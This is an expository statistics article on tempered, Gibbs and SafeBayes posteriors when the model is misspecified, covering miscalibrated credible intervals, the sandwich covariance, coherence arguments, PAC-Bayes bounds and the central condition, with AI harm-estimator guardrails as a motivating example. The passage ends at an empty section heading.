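# Tempered, Gibbs and SafeBayes posteriors for models that are wrong

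## What goes wrong when no hypothesis in the model is true?

In Bayesian inference, an analyst gives each hypothesis in a set a starting weight, then shifts weight toward those under which the observed data had high probability. Bayes' rule, which determines how much weight to shift, assumes that one of the hypotheses generated the data. Tempered posteriors, Gibbs posteriors and the SafeBayes algorithm modify the rule for cases where none did. Tempered posteriors make the data count for less than under the standard rule, Gibbs posteriors score hypotheses by something other than the probability of the data, and SafeBayes is a procedure for choosing how much the data should count.

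In practice, usually no hypothesis in the model is true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that the assumptions of Bayes' rule almost never hold, because nobody can state exact prior beliefs about infinitely many parameter values, and data are increasingly high-dimensional or observational, which makes them hard to model correctly. The wrong model is the more persistent problem because more data generally do not fix it, whereas the prior's influence fades as data accumulate in models with finitely many parameters.

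### The parts of a Bayesian analysis

Each hypothesis is a probability distribution $P_\theta$ over data, with density $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ is a parameter that labels it. The model class is the set of hypotheses under consideration, and the prior $\pi(\theta)$ is the weight each one has before any data arrive. For independent observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability (or density) it gave to all of them together, $\prod_i p_\theta(x_i)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the weights sum to one. This gives the posterior:

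$$\pi(\theta\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{\pi(\theta)\prod_i p_\theta(x_i)}{\int \pi(\theta')\prod_i p_{\theta'}(x_i)\,d\theta'}$$

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 under one hypothesis and 0.8 under another, and both start with weight one half. After a single head the weights are about 0.38 and 0.62. To forecast the next toss, the analyst averages the hypotheses' forecasts with these weights, which gives heads a probability of about 0.68. In general the predictive distribution is

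$$p(x_{\text{new}}\mid x_{1:n})=\int p_\theta(x_{\text{new}})\,\pi(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\,d\theta .$$

Neither hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.68. The average can lie outside the model class. Wu and Martin (2020) note in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that the average can then be closer to the truth than any single member of the class.

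Write $P^*$ for the distribution that really generates the data. The model class is misspecified if no $P_\theta$ equals $P^*$. The posterior still ranks the hypotheses, and the ranking follows their log loss, $-\log p_\theta(x)$, which is small when a hypothesis gave high probability to what happened and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The log of the likelihood is just minus the total log loss on the data. With $\mathbf{E}^*$ for an average over $P^*$, the expected log loss of a hypothesis is $\mathbf{E}^*[-\log p_\theta(X)]$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the hypothesis is

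$$D(P^*\,\|\,P_\theta)=\mathbf{E}^*\!\left[\log\frac{p^*(X)}{p_\theta(X)}\right],$$

and it differs from the expected log loss only by a quantity that does not involve $\theta$. One and the same hypothesis therefore minimizes both. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, call its parameter value optimal; here it is the best-in-class hypothesis, with parameter value $\theta^*$.

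To see why the posterior tends toward it, compare its weight with that of any rival:

$$\log\frac{\pi(\theta^*\mid x_{1:n})}{\pi(\theta\mid x_{1:n})}=\log\frac{\pi(\theta^*)}{\pi(\theta)}+\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{p_{\theta^*}(x_i)}{p_\theta(x_i)}.$$

The prior term stays fixed, while each term in the sum has a positive expectation equal to the difference between the two KL divergences, so the lead grows in proportion to $n$. With an advantage of 0.1 per observation, the odds after 100 observations are roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000 to one. This holds even if the best-in-class hypothesis is poor, as long as it is better than the rest. With finitely many hypotheses and one clear best, this argument shows that the posterior concentrates on the best one. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for infinite classes, under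 conditions on the size of the class and on how much prior weight lies near the best hypotheses.

A harm estimator uses such a posterior to give the probability that a proposed action will cause a specified harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), each hypothesis, or theory, gives its own probability of harm for an action in its context. One simple guardrail averages these probabilities using posterior weights and rejects the action if the average exceeds a threshold. Errors matter most when the estimator is wrongly confident that an action is safe, because the action then goes ahead, whereas an unsure estimator mostly rejects useful actions. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and one theory gives the action a 50% chance of causing harm while every other theory makes it safe. If that theory has a posterior weight of 5%, the average is 2.5%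 and the guardrail rejects the action. If an overconfident posterior has cut the weight to 0.5%, the average is 0.25% and the action goes ahead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", also links neglected rival explanations to overconfidence and harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later design and explicitly concedes that the posterior can itself be mistaken under misspecification, and that the safety argument is relative to that posterior rather than to the truth.

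### Three separate failures

The posterior can settle on the best-in-class hypothesis but have the wrong spread around it. It can also fail to settle there at all. In a regression experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen, the posterior moved to ever more complex hypotheses as the sample grew, although a simple one was best and had substantial prior weight. Or the posterior can settle on the best-in-class hypothesis when that hypothesis is wrong about the quantity the analyst cares about. A repair for one of these problems may not fix another.

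### The wrong spread

An analyst usually reports uncertainty as a credible interval, a range that holds, say, 95% of the posterior weight. Its coverage is the share of repeated data sets in which such an interval contains its target. When the model class is correct and smooth in its parameters, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem implies that a 95% credible interval has about 95% coverage in large samples. This is because the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ (the parameter value with the highest likelihood), and its width matches how much $\hat\theta$ varies from one data set to the next.

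Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what remains of this when the model class is wrong. The posterior is still approximately normal and still centred on $\hat\theta$, which now estimates the best-in-class value $\theta^*$. The width no longer matches. Two matrices are needed to say by how much, or two numbers if there is a single parameter. The first is the curvature of the expected log loss at its minimum, which measures how steeply the loss rises as $\theta$ moves away from $\theta^*$:

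$$V=-\,\mathbf{E}^*\!\left[\frac{\partial^2\log p_\theta(X)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^\top}\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

The other concerns the score, $s(X)=\partial\log p_\theta(X)/\partial\theta$ at $\theta^*$, which is the direction and force with which one observation pulls on the estimate. The scores average to zero under the truth, and their covariance measures how much the pull varies between observations:

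$$\Lambda=\mathbf{E}^*\!\left[s(X)\,s(X)^\top\right]$$

In large samples the posterior has covariance $V^{-1}/n$. The estimate $\hat\theta$ has covariance $V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}/n$, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance because $\Lambda$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. (Anyone who looks this up should use the version that follows Lemma 2.2 of the 2012 paper; the one in its introduction has the inverses on the wrong factors.)

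Both formulas come from short expansions. Near its peak the log likelihood is roughly a downward parabola, $\log L(\theta)\approx\log L(\hat\theta)-\tfrac n2(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top V(\theta-\hat\theta)$. Exponentiating that gives a normal density with covariance $V^{-1}/n$, and over so narrow a range the prior is practically constant. For the estimate, start from the fact that at $\hat\theta$ the derivatives of the log likelihood sum to zero. Expanding that condition around $\theta^*$ gives

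$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx V^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s(x_i).$$

The average score has covariance $\Lambda/n$, and the factor $V^{-1}$ enters once from each side.

If the best-in-class hypothesis is true, $\Lambda=V$ and the sandwich reduces to $V^{-1}$. Differentiating $\int p_\theta=1$ twice shows that the expected curvature equals the variance of the score when both are averaged under $p_\theta$. When they are averaged under a different distribution $P^*$, the two can differ. Bayes' rule does not compare them, so it does not detect the difference.

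The theorem requires independent observations, a finite number of parameters, a unique and sufficiently smooth minimum of the KL divergence, a prior density that is continuous and positive around that minimum, and data that can statistically separate $\theta^*$ from distant values. The ordinary theorem has comparable conditions, so the wrong spread occurs even in well-behaved problems.

The simplest example can be worked out exactly. Let the model class consist of the normal distributions $N(\theta,1)$ with unknown mean $\theta$, and let the data be $n=100$ observations from $N(\theta^*,4)$. The model can match the true mean, but its assumed variance is a quarter of the true one. The log density is $-(x-\theta)^2/2$ plus a constant, so its second derivative is $-1$ and $V=1$. The score is $x-\theta^*$, with variance $\Lambda=4$. Under a flat prior, the posterior is normal around the sample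 mean $\bar x$ with variance $1/100$, a standard deviation of 0.1, whereas the actual sampling variance of $\bar x$ is $4/100$, a standard deviation of 0.2.

The nominal 95% interval is therefore $\bar x\pm0.196$. It contains $\theta^*$ when the sample mean lands within 0.196 of $\theta^*$, or 0.98 real standard deviations. This happens in about 67% of data sets, so the interval misses about one time in three instead of one in twenty. Actual 95% coverage requires $\bar x\pm0.392$, which is twice as wide. With 10,000 observations the two standard deviations shrink to 0.01 and 0.02, but the coverage is still 67%.

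Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example with a general true variance. Keeping $n=100$ and the assumed variance of 1, the arithmetic comes out as follows:

| True standard deviation of the data | Posterior standard deviation | Real standard deviation of the sample mean | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% |
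| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 16% |

The posterior standard deviation is the same in every row because, with a fixed variance, it depends only on the sample size. Coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero. It can also be too high, so misspecification doesn't always cause overconfidence. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reports that in models with several layers of parameters, the posterior variance can be larger than, equal to or smaller than the real one, depending on the true distribution. With several parameters, a posterior can be too narrow in one direction and too wide in another.

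A credible interval expresses belief given the model class, so a Bayesian might object that it guarantees nothing about repeated data sets. But if the analyst does not believe the model class, the interval does not express the analyst's belief either. Analysts usually rely on the ordinary Bernstein-von Mises theorem to make belief and coverage agree in large samples, but that agreement fails when no hypothesis in the model is true. The frequency of errors is hard to dismiss for a guardrail, because harm occurs at the actual error rate, not the rate the model predicts.

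### The wrong target

Even if the interval had correct coverage, meaning that it contained $\theta^*$ as often as it should, $\theta^*$ might not be what anyone wants to estimate. Wu and Martin observe that the best-in-class parameter generally has no real-life interpretation, though there are exceptions. In exponential families, a broad group of standard models that includes the normal example, the mean under the best-in-class hypothesis equals the true mean. Grünwald and van Ommen call a task "associated" if the KL-best hypothesis is also suitable for it. In linear regression with a fixed noise variance, the associated task is prediction under squared error.

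Outside those tasks, the best-in-class hypothesis may be badly wrong. In the normal example, suppose that harm occurs when the next observation exceeds $\theta^*+3$. Under the best-in-class hypothesis, $N(\theta^*,1)$, this has a probability of about 0.13%. Its true probability is about 6.7%, fifty times as high. The predictive distribution is hardly better, giving 0.14% if the sample mean happens to equal $\theta^*$. Doubling the posterior standard deviation, which would restore the interval's 95% coverage, raises the figure only to 0.16%, because the error does not come from the spread of the posterior over the mean.

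Log loss also lets a few extreme observations decide which hypothesis is best, because it grows without limit as a hypothesis's probability for an observation approaches zero. Jewson warns that slightly changing the tails of the model, or removing one outlier, can lead to very different inferences. Suppose that 99% of a sensor's readings scatter around 0 and the remaining 1% are faulty readings of 100. The best-in-class mean for $N(\theta,1)$ is then 1. With 10,000 readings the posterior standard deviation is 0.01, so the posterior is centred about 100 posterior standard deviations from 0, where nearly all the readings lie. A mean of 1 is the right target for an analyst who wants the long-run average of the readings, but not for one who wants to know what a working sensor would show.

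The same question arises for harm estimators. In the Bayesian-oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues assume for their harm bounds that the true theory has positive prior weight. They remark that when the true theory is outside the class, the theories closest to it in KL divergence can replace it in their result on posterior convergence. But this closeness is an average over the observations the theories were fitted to, so it does not guarantee that their harm probabilities are right.

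## What are power, tempered and Gibbs posteriors, and what justifies them?

To make the data count for less, an analyst can raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. The result is the generalized posterior, which statisticians also call a power, tempered or fractional posterior:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,\big[\prod_i p_\theta(x_i)\big]^{\eta}}{\int \pi(\theta')\,\big[\prod_i p_{\theta'}(x_i)\big]^{\eta}\,d\theta'}$$

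Setting $\eta=1$ gives standard Bayes, and $\eta=0$ leaves the prior unchanged. In between, the power multiplies the log of every likelihood ratio by $\eta$. At $\eta=0.5$, the odds of 22,000 to one in the earlier example fall to about 148 to one.

The Gibbs posterior replaces log loss with any loss $\ell(\theta,x)$ that scores a parameter value against an observation. With $L_n(\theta)=\sum_i\ell(\theta,x_i)$ for the total loss,

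$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\propto\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\eta L_n(\theta)}.$$

If the loss is $-\log p_\theta(x)$, the exponential becomes $\big[\prod_i p_\theta(x_i)\big]^\eta$, so the generalized posterior is the Gibbs posterior for log loss. Under other losses, $\theta$ need not label a probability distribution. It can be a median, for which the usual loss is $|\theta-x|$. For the sensor with occasional faulty readings, that loss is smallest near 0 instead of at 1. But a median alone does not specify a distribution for new data, so a Gibbs posterior over medians has no predictive distribution.

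### What the learning rate does to the sample size

Linear regression shows the effect exactly. Let each response be $y_i=x_i\beta$ plus normal noise with known variance $\sigma^2$, let $X$ be the matrix with rows $x_i$, and let the prior on the coefficients be $N(\bar\beta_0,\sigma^2\Sigma_0)$. Grünwald and van Ommen give the generalized posterior as a normal distribution with covariance $\sigma^2\Sigma_{n,\eta}$ and mean $\bar\beta_{n,\eta}$, where

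$$\Sigma_{n,\eta}=\big(\Sigma_0^{-1}+\eta X^\top X\big)^{-1},\qquad \bar\beta_{n,\eta}=\Sigma_{n,\eta}\big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\bar\beta_0+\eta X^\top y\big).$$

Both $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ are sums with one term per observation, and $\eta$ enters the posterior only by multiplying these sums, so the posterior is about as wide as an ordinary one based on $\eta n$ observations.

*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) gives a one-parameter example in which raising the likelihood to the power $\eta$ has exactly the same effect as changing the sample size from $n$ to $n\eta$ while keeping the same sample average. For normal data with known variance $\sigma^2$ and a $N(0,1)$ prior on the mean, the posterior has mean $\frac{n\eta}{\sigma^2+n\eta}\bar x$ and variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n\eta}$, so $n$ and $\eta$ enter only through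 their product. If $\sigma^2=1$, $n=100$ and $\eta=0.25$, the variance is $1/26$, the same as for an ordinary posterior based on 25 observations.

Unlike throwing away 75 observations, this still averages all 100 in the sample mean $\bar x$, so the estimate stays as stable as before and only the stated uncertainty grows. The posterior standard deviation is now about 0.2, which matches the true standard deviation of the sample mean if the data have variance 4.

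When the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known, tempering is equivalent to assuming a variance of $\sigma^2/\eta$. This no longer holds when the analyst also estimates the variance. In Grünwald and van Ommen's formulas for that case, $\eta$ scales both the number of observations and their sum of squares, so the estimated noise variance barely changes while the posterior over the coefficients widens.

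### Similar names for different things

Some authors raise the whole posterior, including the prior, to a power $\eta$. For a normal prior $N(0,v)$, this is the same as tempering the likelihood and widening the prior to $N(0,v/\eta)$. If two hypotheses have prior probabilities of 1% and 99%, raising the prior to the power 0.5 increases the smaller probability to about 9% before any data arrive, and the two probabilities become equal as the power approaches zero. The generalized posterior keeps the prior unchanged, so when $\eta$ is near zero the probabilities stay close to 1% and 99%.

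When hypotheses come in groups, such as regression models with different numbers of predictors, it also matters which likelihood is raised to the power $\eta$. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that tempering each member's likelihood is not the same as tempering the group's average likelihood. Suppose one hypothesis is a fair coin and the other is a group of two equally weighted coins whose heads probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. After one head, the fair coin's likelihood and the group's average likelihood are both 0.5, so Bayes' rule favors neither. If each coin's likelihood is tempered with $\eta=0.5$, the fair coin's factor is $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.707$, while the group's is the average of $\sqrt{0.2}$ and $\sqrt{0.8}$, about 0.671. For $\eta$ below 1, tempering the members' likelihoods lowers a group's weight when its members disagree.

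The term "power posterior" is also used in a method for computing the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. The marginal likelihood is used to compare models but is often hard to calculate. Let $Z(\eta)$ be the prior average of the likelihood raised to the power $\eta$. The derivative of $\log Z(\eta)$ equals the average log likelihood under the power posterior, so integrating that average from $\eta=0$ to $\eta=1$ gives the log marginal likelihood. This method uses powers below 1 only to compute a quantity from standard Bayesian inference.

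A power prior discounts old data when an analyst uses them to build a prior for new data. Lee and colleagues mention a drug trial in adults that informs a trial in children. The analyst raises the adult likelihood to a power below 1 and counts the children's data in full, because the two groups may have different parameters even if the model is right for each.

### The posterior as the solution of an optimization problem

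Suppose the analyst may choose any distribution $q$ over hypotheses after seeing the data, wants a low average loss, and pays for moving away from the prior:

$$F(q)=\mathbf{E}_{\theta\sim q}[L_n(\theta)]+\frac1\eta D(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The Gibbs posterior is the unique minimizer. To see this, let $Z=\int\pi(\theta)e^{-\eta L_n(\theta)}d\theta$ be its normalizing constant. Taking logs of $\pi_\eta=\pi e^{-\eta L_n}/Z$ and solving for the loss gives

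$$L_n(\theta)=\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi_\eta(\theta)}-\log Z\right].$$

When this goes into $F(q)$, the prior cancels:

$$F(q)=\frac1\eta D(q\,\|\,\pi_\eta)-\frac1\eta\log Z.$$

Only the divergence depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=\pi_\eta$ and positive otherwise.

The two coins with heads probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 show the trade-off between the loss and the penalty for moving away from the prior. After one head and with $\eta=1$, keeping the prior weights of one half gives a loss of 0.458 and no penalty. Putting all the weight on the 0.8 coin cuts the loss to 0.223 but adds a penalty of 0.693, for a total of 0.916. The Bayesian weights, 0.38 and 0.62, give a total of 0.431. At $\eta=0.5$ the penalty for any given weights doubles, and the best weights are 0.44 and 0.56.

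PAC-Bayes theory (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct") arrives at the same formula without treating the weights as beliefs. It limits how badly a hypothesis drawn at random from $q$ can do on new data. Let the losses lie between 0 and 1, let the observations be independent draws from one distribution, and let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss of $\theta$ on a new one. For a prior and an $\eta$ fixed in advance, a standard bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $q$ at once:

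$$\mathbf{E}_{\theta\sim q}[R(\theta)]\le\frac1n\left\{\mathbf{E}_{\theta\sim q}[L_n(\theta)]+\frac1\eta D(q\,\|\,\pi)\right\}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\eta n}+\frac\eta8.$$

The braces contain $F(q)$, so the Gibbs posterior gives the tightest guarantee. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the gap between real and observed loss for each hypothesis, averages over the prior, and uses the identity above to extend the result to every $q$.

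The bound is an attractive foundation because it holds even if no hypothesis is true. This version does not cover log loss, however, because log loss is unbounded. The guarantee applies to a randomly drawn hypothesis, whereas a harm estimator usually averages forecasts. The $\eta$ that gives the best bound shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, so it is not a constant discount across sample sizes. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, make the more basic objection that minimizing an upper bound on error does not justify reading the result as a belief.

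### The coherence argument

Bissiri and colleagues wanted a rule for beliefs. Their unknown is the parameter value that minimizes expected loss under the true distribution, which exists whether or not the model class contains the truth. They ask what function $\psi$ could turn a loss and a prior into a posterior, and their central demand is that data arriving in two batches should lead to the same posterior as the same data arriving together:

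$$\psi\big[\ell(\theta,x_2),\,\psi\{\ell(\theta,x_1),\pi(\theta)\}\big]=\psi\big[\ell(\theta,x_1)+\ell(\theta,x_2),\,\pi(\theta)\big].$$

They add four assumptions:

- Restricting attention to a subset of hypotheses before updating gives the same result as doing so afterwards.
- Raising the loss on some hypotheses, and leaving the rest alone, lowers their total weight.
- A loss that is the same for all hypotheses leaves the prior unchanged.
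- Adding a constant to the loss makes no difference.

The following sketch explains the exponential. Under the restriction assumption, the relative weight of two hypotheses does not depend on what else is in the class. Suppose an observation multiplies each hypothesis's weight by a factor $g(\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the hypothesis's loss on that observation. Batching requires $g(a)g(b)=g(a+b)$, and the only decreasing functions that satisfy this are $g(\ell)=e^{-w\ell}$ with $w>0$. A factor such as $1/(1+\ell)$ fails because two losses of 1 give $1/4$ in succession but $1/3$ together. The formal theorem covers a set of three hypotheses. Bissiri and colleagues call the extension to countably many straightforward but say that general parameter spaces need more work.

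Their second derivation minimizes expected loss plus an unspecified penalty for moving away from the prior. If updating in batches must give the same posterior as updating on all the data at once, the penalty has to be the KL divergence. *On Bayesian Learning from Bernoulli Observations* (Bissiri and Walker, 2009) cites a related result that, within the broad family of g-divergences, only KL lets the solution at one stage serve as the prior for the next.

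Neither derivation determines $w$, which is the learning rate. The rule $e^{-w\ell}$ satisfies all five assumptions for every positive $w$, but the choice matters a great deal. According to *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017), too large a value exaggerates the information in the data and too small a value understates it. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) extends the argument to a loss with two parts, each with its own learning rate.

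### How far the argument reaches

The argument less clearly justifies tempering an ordinary likelihood. Bissiri and colleagues leave the scale $w$ open for general losses but set $w=1$ for log loss, even when the model is wrong. Wu and Martin argue that the posterior needs a learning rate for log loss too, because multiplying the loss by a constant does not change which hypothesis is best in class. Probability theory fixes the scale at 1 if a hypothesis is true, but none of the five assumptions fixes it otherwise, so Wu and Martin's reading fits them better.

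McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) show in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a Gibbs posterior is not always a belief. They distinguish belief posteriors, which come from conditioning a joint probability model on data, from decision posteriors, which are weights chosen to trade loss against departure from a default. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is a belief posterior only if $e^{-\eta\ell(\theta,x)}$, multiplied by some factor that depends on the data alone, is a genuine likelihood. The normal model with known variance meets this condition, since tempering just changes the variance. A model of three coins with heads probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 does not meet it at $\eta=0.5$. For the tempered probabilities of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins to sum to one, the factors for heads and tails must both be about 0.745, but then the fair coin's probabilities sum to 1.054.

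The forecasts can fail this test even when the weights pass it. Grünwald and van Ommen note that for $\eta\ne1$ the predictive probabilities of successive outcomes no longer multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence. With the 0.5 and 0.8 coins, the initial forecast is 0.65 for a head and 0.445 for two heads, which implies 0.685 for a second head after a first. At $\eta=0.5$, the forecast after a first head is 0.668. A bookmaker who knows the rule can sell the analyst a bet on the second head at 0.685, refundable if the first toss is tails, and buy it back at 0.668 after a head. With a small side bet on the first toss, the analyst loses about 0.011 for each bet that pays 1, whether the first toss is heads or tails. Standard Bayes avoids this loss, but it requires the analyst to bet according to a model they don't believe.

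Bissiri and colleagues justify the expected-loss term by citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, but the complete objective is not an expected utility. McAlinn and Takanashi show that, under expected utility alone, all the weight should go to the single best hypothesis, barring ties. The spread of a decision posterior therefore comes entirely from the penalty for leaving the prior, and the amount of spread depends on $\eta$. So a 5% weight on a dangerous theory is not necessarily a 5% degree of belief in it. McAlinn and Takanashi also derive the KL penalty from their own axioms. The main axiom requires that independent subproblems not affect each other, which they warn is unreasonable for dependent time series or interacting networks.

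### Estimating the rate from the same data

Updating in batches gives the same posterior as updating all at once if $\eta$ is fixed, but generally not if the data determine $\eta$. Suppose a procedure picks $\eta=1$ from one batch, 0.4 from the next, and 0.6 from the two combined, and that one hypothesis's log loss is 10 units lower than its rival's in the first batch and 2 units lower in the second. From equal prior weights, updating in two steps gives log odds of $1\times10+0.4\times2=10.8$, or about 49,000 to one. Updating once gives $0.6\times12=7.2$, or about 1,300 to one. The analyst can always reprocess all the data from the original prior, but then the posterior from the first batch no longer serves as the prior for the second. SafeBayes scores predictions one after another, so it can also choose a different $\eta$ when the same observations come in a different order.

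Noisy estimates of $\eta$ are only one source of the conflict. Under the five assumptions, the posterior depends on the data only through the total loss, and terms that do not involve $\theta$ have no effect. For the class $N(\theta,1)$, the total log loss is $n(\theta-\bar x)^2/2$ plus a constant, and the scatter of the data around their mean affects only that constant. A hundred observations with variance 4 must therefore produce the same posterior as a hundred with variance 1 and the same mean, although the estimate is twice as uncertain. To make the posterior's width depend on the scatter, an analyst has to enlarge the model class or give up one of the assumptions. If the class cannot be enlarged, consistency across batches looks like the better assumption to give up, because an update that satisfies it can still be overconfident in every batch.

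Giving $\eta$ a prior and updating it along with $\theta$ can let an arbitrary convention decide the learning rate. Adding a constant $c$ to the loss of each observation leaves the posterior over $\theta$ unchanged for any given $\eta$, but it multiplies the normalizing constant by $e^{-\eta cn}$, and the normalizing constant would act as the likelihood for $\eta$. Bissiri and colleagues suggest an extra loss term for the scale, which adds another constant for the analyst to choose. Lee and colleagues say that a prior alone cannot make $\eta$ learnable jointly with the other parameters from the same data, and use held-out data instead. Researchers continue to propose new selection rules, including one in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026).

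### Early uses of the power

The power was originally introduced for reasons other than wrong models. Grünwald and van Ommen trace the Gibbs posterior back at least to Vovk's work of 1990. In 1991 Barron and Cover proved consistency theorems for minimum description length, a method that picks the hypothesis with the shortest combined code for itself and the data. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, these theorems hold for any $\eta<1$ but need additional assumptions at $\eta=1$. Walker and Hjort proved a similar result for generalized posteriors in 2001. Wu and Martin report that when the model is correct, any $\eta<1$ gives consistency under local conditions on the prior, roughly that the prior puts enough weight near the truth. Standard Bayes also needs global conditions, which usually limit the size of the model class. In 2006 Zhang extended the approach to study how fast the posterior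 concentrates, and gave an example where the posterior behaves anomalously at $\eta=1$.

The simplification comes from one expectation. If $p^*$ is the true density, the tempered likelihood ratio of a false hypothesis to the truth averages

$$\mathbf{E}^*\!\left[\left(\frac{p_\theta(X)}{p^*(X)}\right)^{\eta}\right]=\int p_\theta(x)^{\eta}\,p^*(x)^{1-\eta}\,dx,$$

which is below 1 whenever $0<\eta<1$. For a true $N(0,1)$, a false $N(1,1)$ and $\eta=0.5$, it is about 0.88 per observation, and about four in a million over 100 observations. The prior weights sum to one, so the combined weight of all clearly false hypotheses also shrinks exponentially on average relative to the truth, even if there are infinitely many of them. At $\eta=1$ the expectation for $N(1,1)$ is exactly 1 at every sample size. Each false hypothesis still tends to lose, but in an infinite class some may keep fitting by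 luck, and the proof has to rule that out separately. Grünwald proposed a power below 1 as a remedy for misspecification only in 2011 and 2012.

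## Why can a smaller learning rate help?

Lowering η widens the posterior, so it can correct one that is too narrow. It can also help when the posterior puts most of its weight on bad hypotheses, but the reason is less obvious, because multiplying every log likelihood ratio by the same number leaves the likelihood ranking of the hypotheses unchanged. The benefit depends on how often a worse hypothesis fits the data better by luck, and on how much weight it gains when it does.

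### The central condition

Write $R_\theta(x)=p_\theta(x)/p_{\theta^*}(x)$ for the likelihood ratio of a hypothesis to the best-in-class one on a single observation. If the best-in-class hypothesis is true, the average of this ratio is at most 1. If it is not true, the average can be larger, which means that a worse hypothesis sometimes wins by more than its losses can offset. The central condition at rate η rules this out for the tempered ratio:

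$$\mathbf{E}^*\big[R_\theta(X)^\eta\big]\le 1\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

The critical rate $\bar\eta$ is the largest η at which this holds. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) shows that many older conditions for learning quickly from data are special cases of the central condition or of a close relative, and that the two are equivalent under weak assumptions. One of these older conditions, the Bernstein condition, limits the squared difference in loss between a hypothesis and the best one, so it restricts both how much a bad hypothesis can beat the best one by and how much it can lose by. The central condition restricts only the first, so a bad hypothesis may lose by any amount.

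Grünwald and van Ommen use the condition to turn a wrong model into a correct one. For each hypothesis, define a reweighted density

$$q_\theta(x)=p^*(x)\,R_\theta(x)^\eta .$$

The total probability of $q_\theta$ is $\mathbf{E}^*[R_\theta(X)^\eta]$, which is at most 1 under the central condition. If it is less than 1, we assign the missing probability to an extra outcome that never occurs. The densities $q_\theta$ then form an ordinary model class. At $\theta=\theta^*$ the ratio is 1 everywhere, so $q_{\theta^*}=p^*$, which means the best hypothesis in the original class corresponds to the true distribution in the new one.

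Now apply standard Bayes to the reweighted class:

$$\frac{\pi(\theta)\prod_i p^*(x_i)\,\big[p_\theta(x_i)/p_{\theta^*}(x_i)\big]^\eta}{\int\pi(\theta')\prod_i p^*(x_i)\,\big[p_{\theta'}(x_i)/p_{\theta^*}(x_i)\big]^\eta d\theta'}=\frac{\pi(\theta)\prod_i p_\theta(x_i)^\eta}{\int\pi(\theta')\prod_i p_{\theta'}(x_i)^\eta d\theta'}.$$

The factors $p^*(x_i)$ and $p_{\theta^*}(x_i)^\eta$ are the same for every hypothesis, so they cancel, and the right-hand side is the generalized posterior. At or below the critical rate, the generalized posterior is therefore a standard posterior in a class that contains the truth, and theorems about correctly specified models apply to it. The reweighted class involves the unknown $p^*$, so nobody could write it down, but it is used only in the proof.

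The price is speed. The divergence of a reweighted hypothesis from the truth is

$$D(P^*\,\|\,Q_\theta)=\eta\,\big[D(P^*\,\|\,P_\theta)-D(P^*\,\|\,P_{\theta^*})\big],$$

so each observation separates a bad hypothesis from the best one by only η times as much as under standard Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen put the resulting error at order $(\log n)/(\eta n)$ instead of $(\log n)/n$, a constant factor if η is fixed.

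The condition also limits how misleading the posterior can become as data arrive. Suppose the best-in-class hypothesis has positive prior weight. Each new observation multiplies each rival's contribution to the total odds against it by $R_\theta^\eta$, which averages at most 1, so the total does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, these odds have at most a $1/K$ chance of ever reaching $K$ times their starting value. Bengio and colleagues base their harm bound on the same fact for a class that contains the true theory.

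If the central condition holds at η, it holds at every smaller positive rate η′. The function $t^{\eta'/\eta}$ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

$$\mathbf{E}^*\big[R_\theta^{\eta'}\big]\le\big(\mathbf{E}^*\big[R_\theta^{\eta}\big]\big)^{\eta'/\eta}\le1.$$

For a single hypothesis, $\mathbf{E}^*[R_\theta^\eta]$ is a convex function of η that equals 1 at η = 0. If it is finite for some positive η, its initial slope is minus the hypothesis's excess expected log loss. For a hypothesis strictly worse than the best, the function therefore falls below 1 at first, though it may rise above 1 again at larger η. Each such hypothesis has a positive limit on η below which the function stays at or under 1. The critical rate is the lowest of these limits, and in an infinite class they can get arbitrarily close to zero.

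### The normal example

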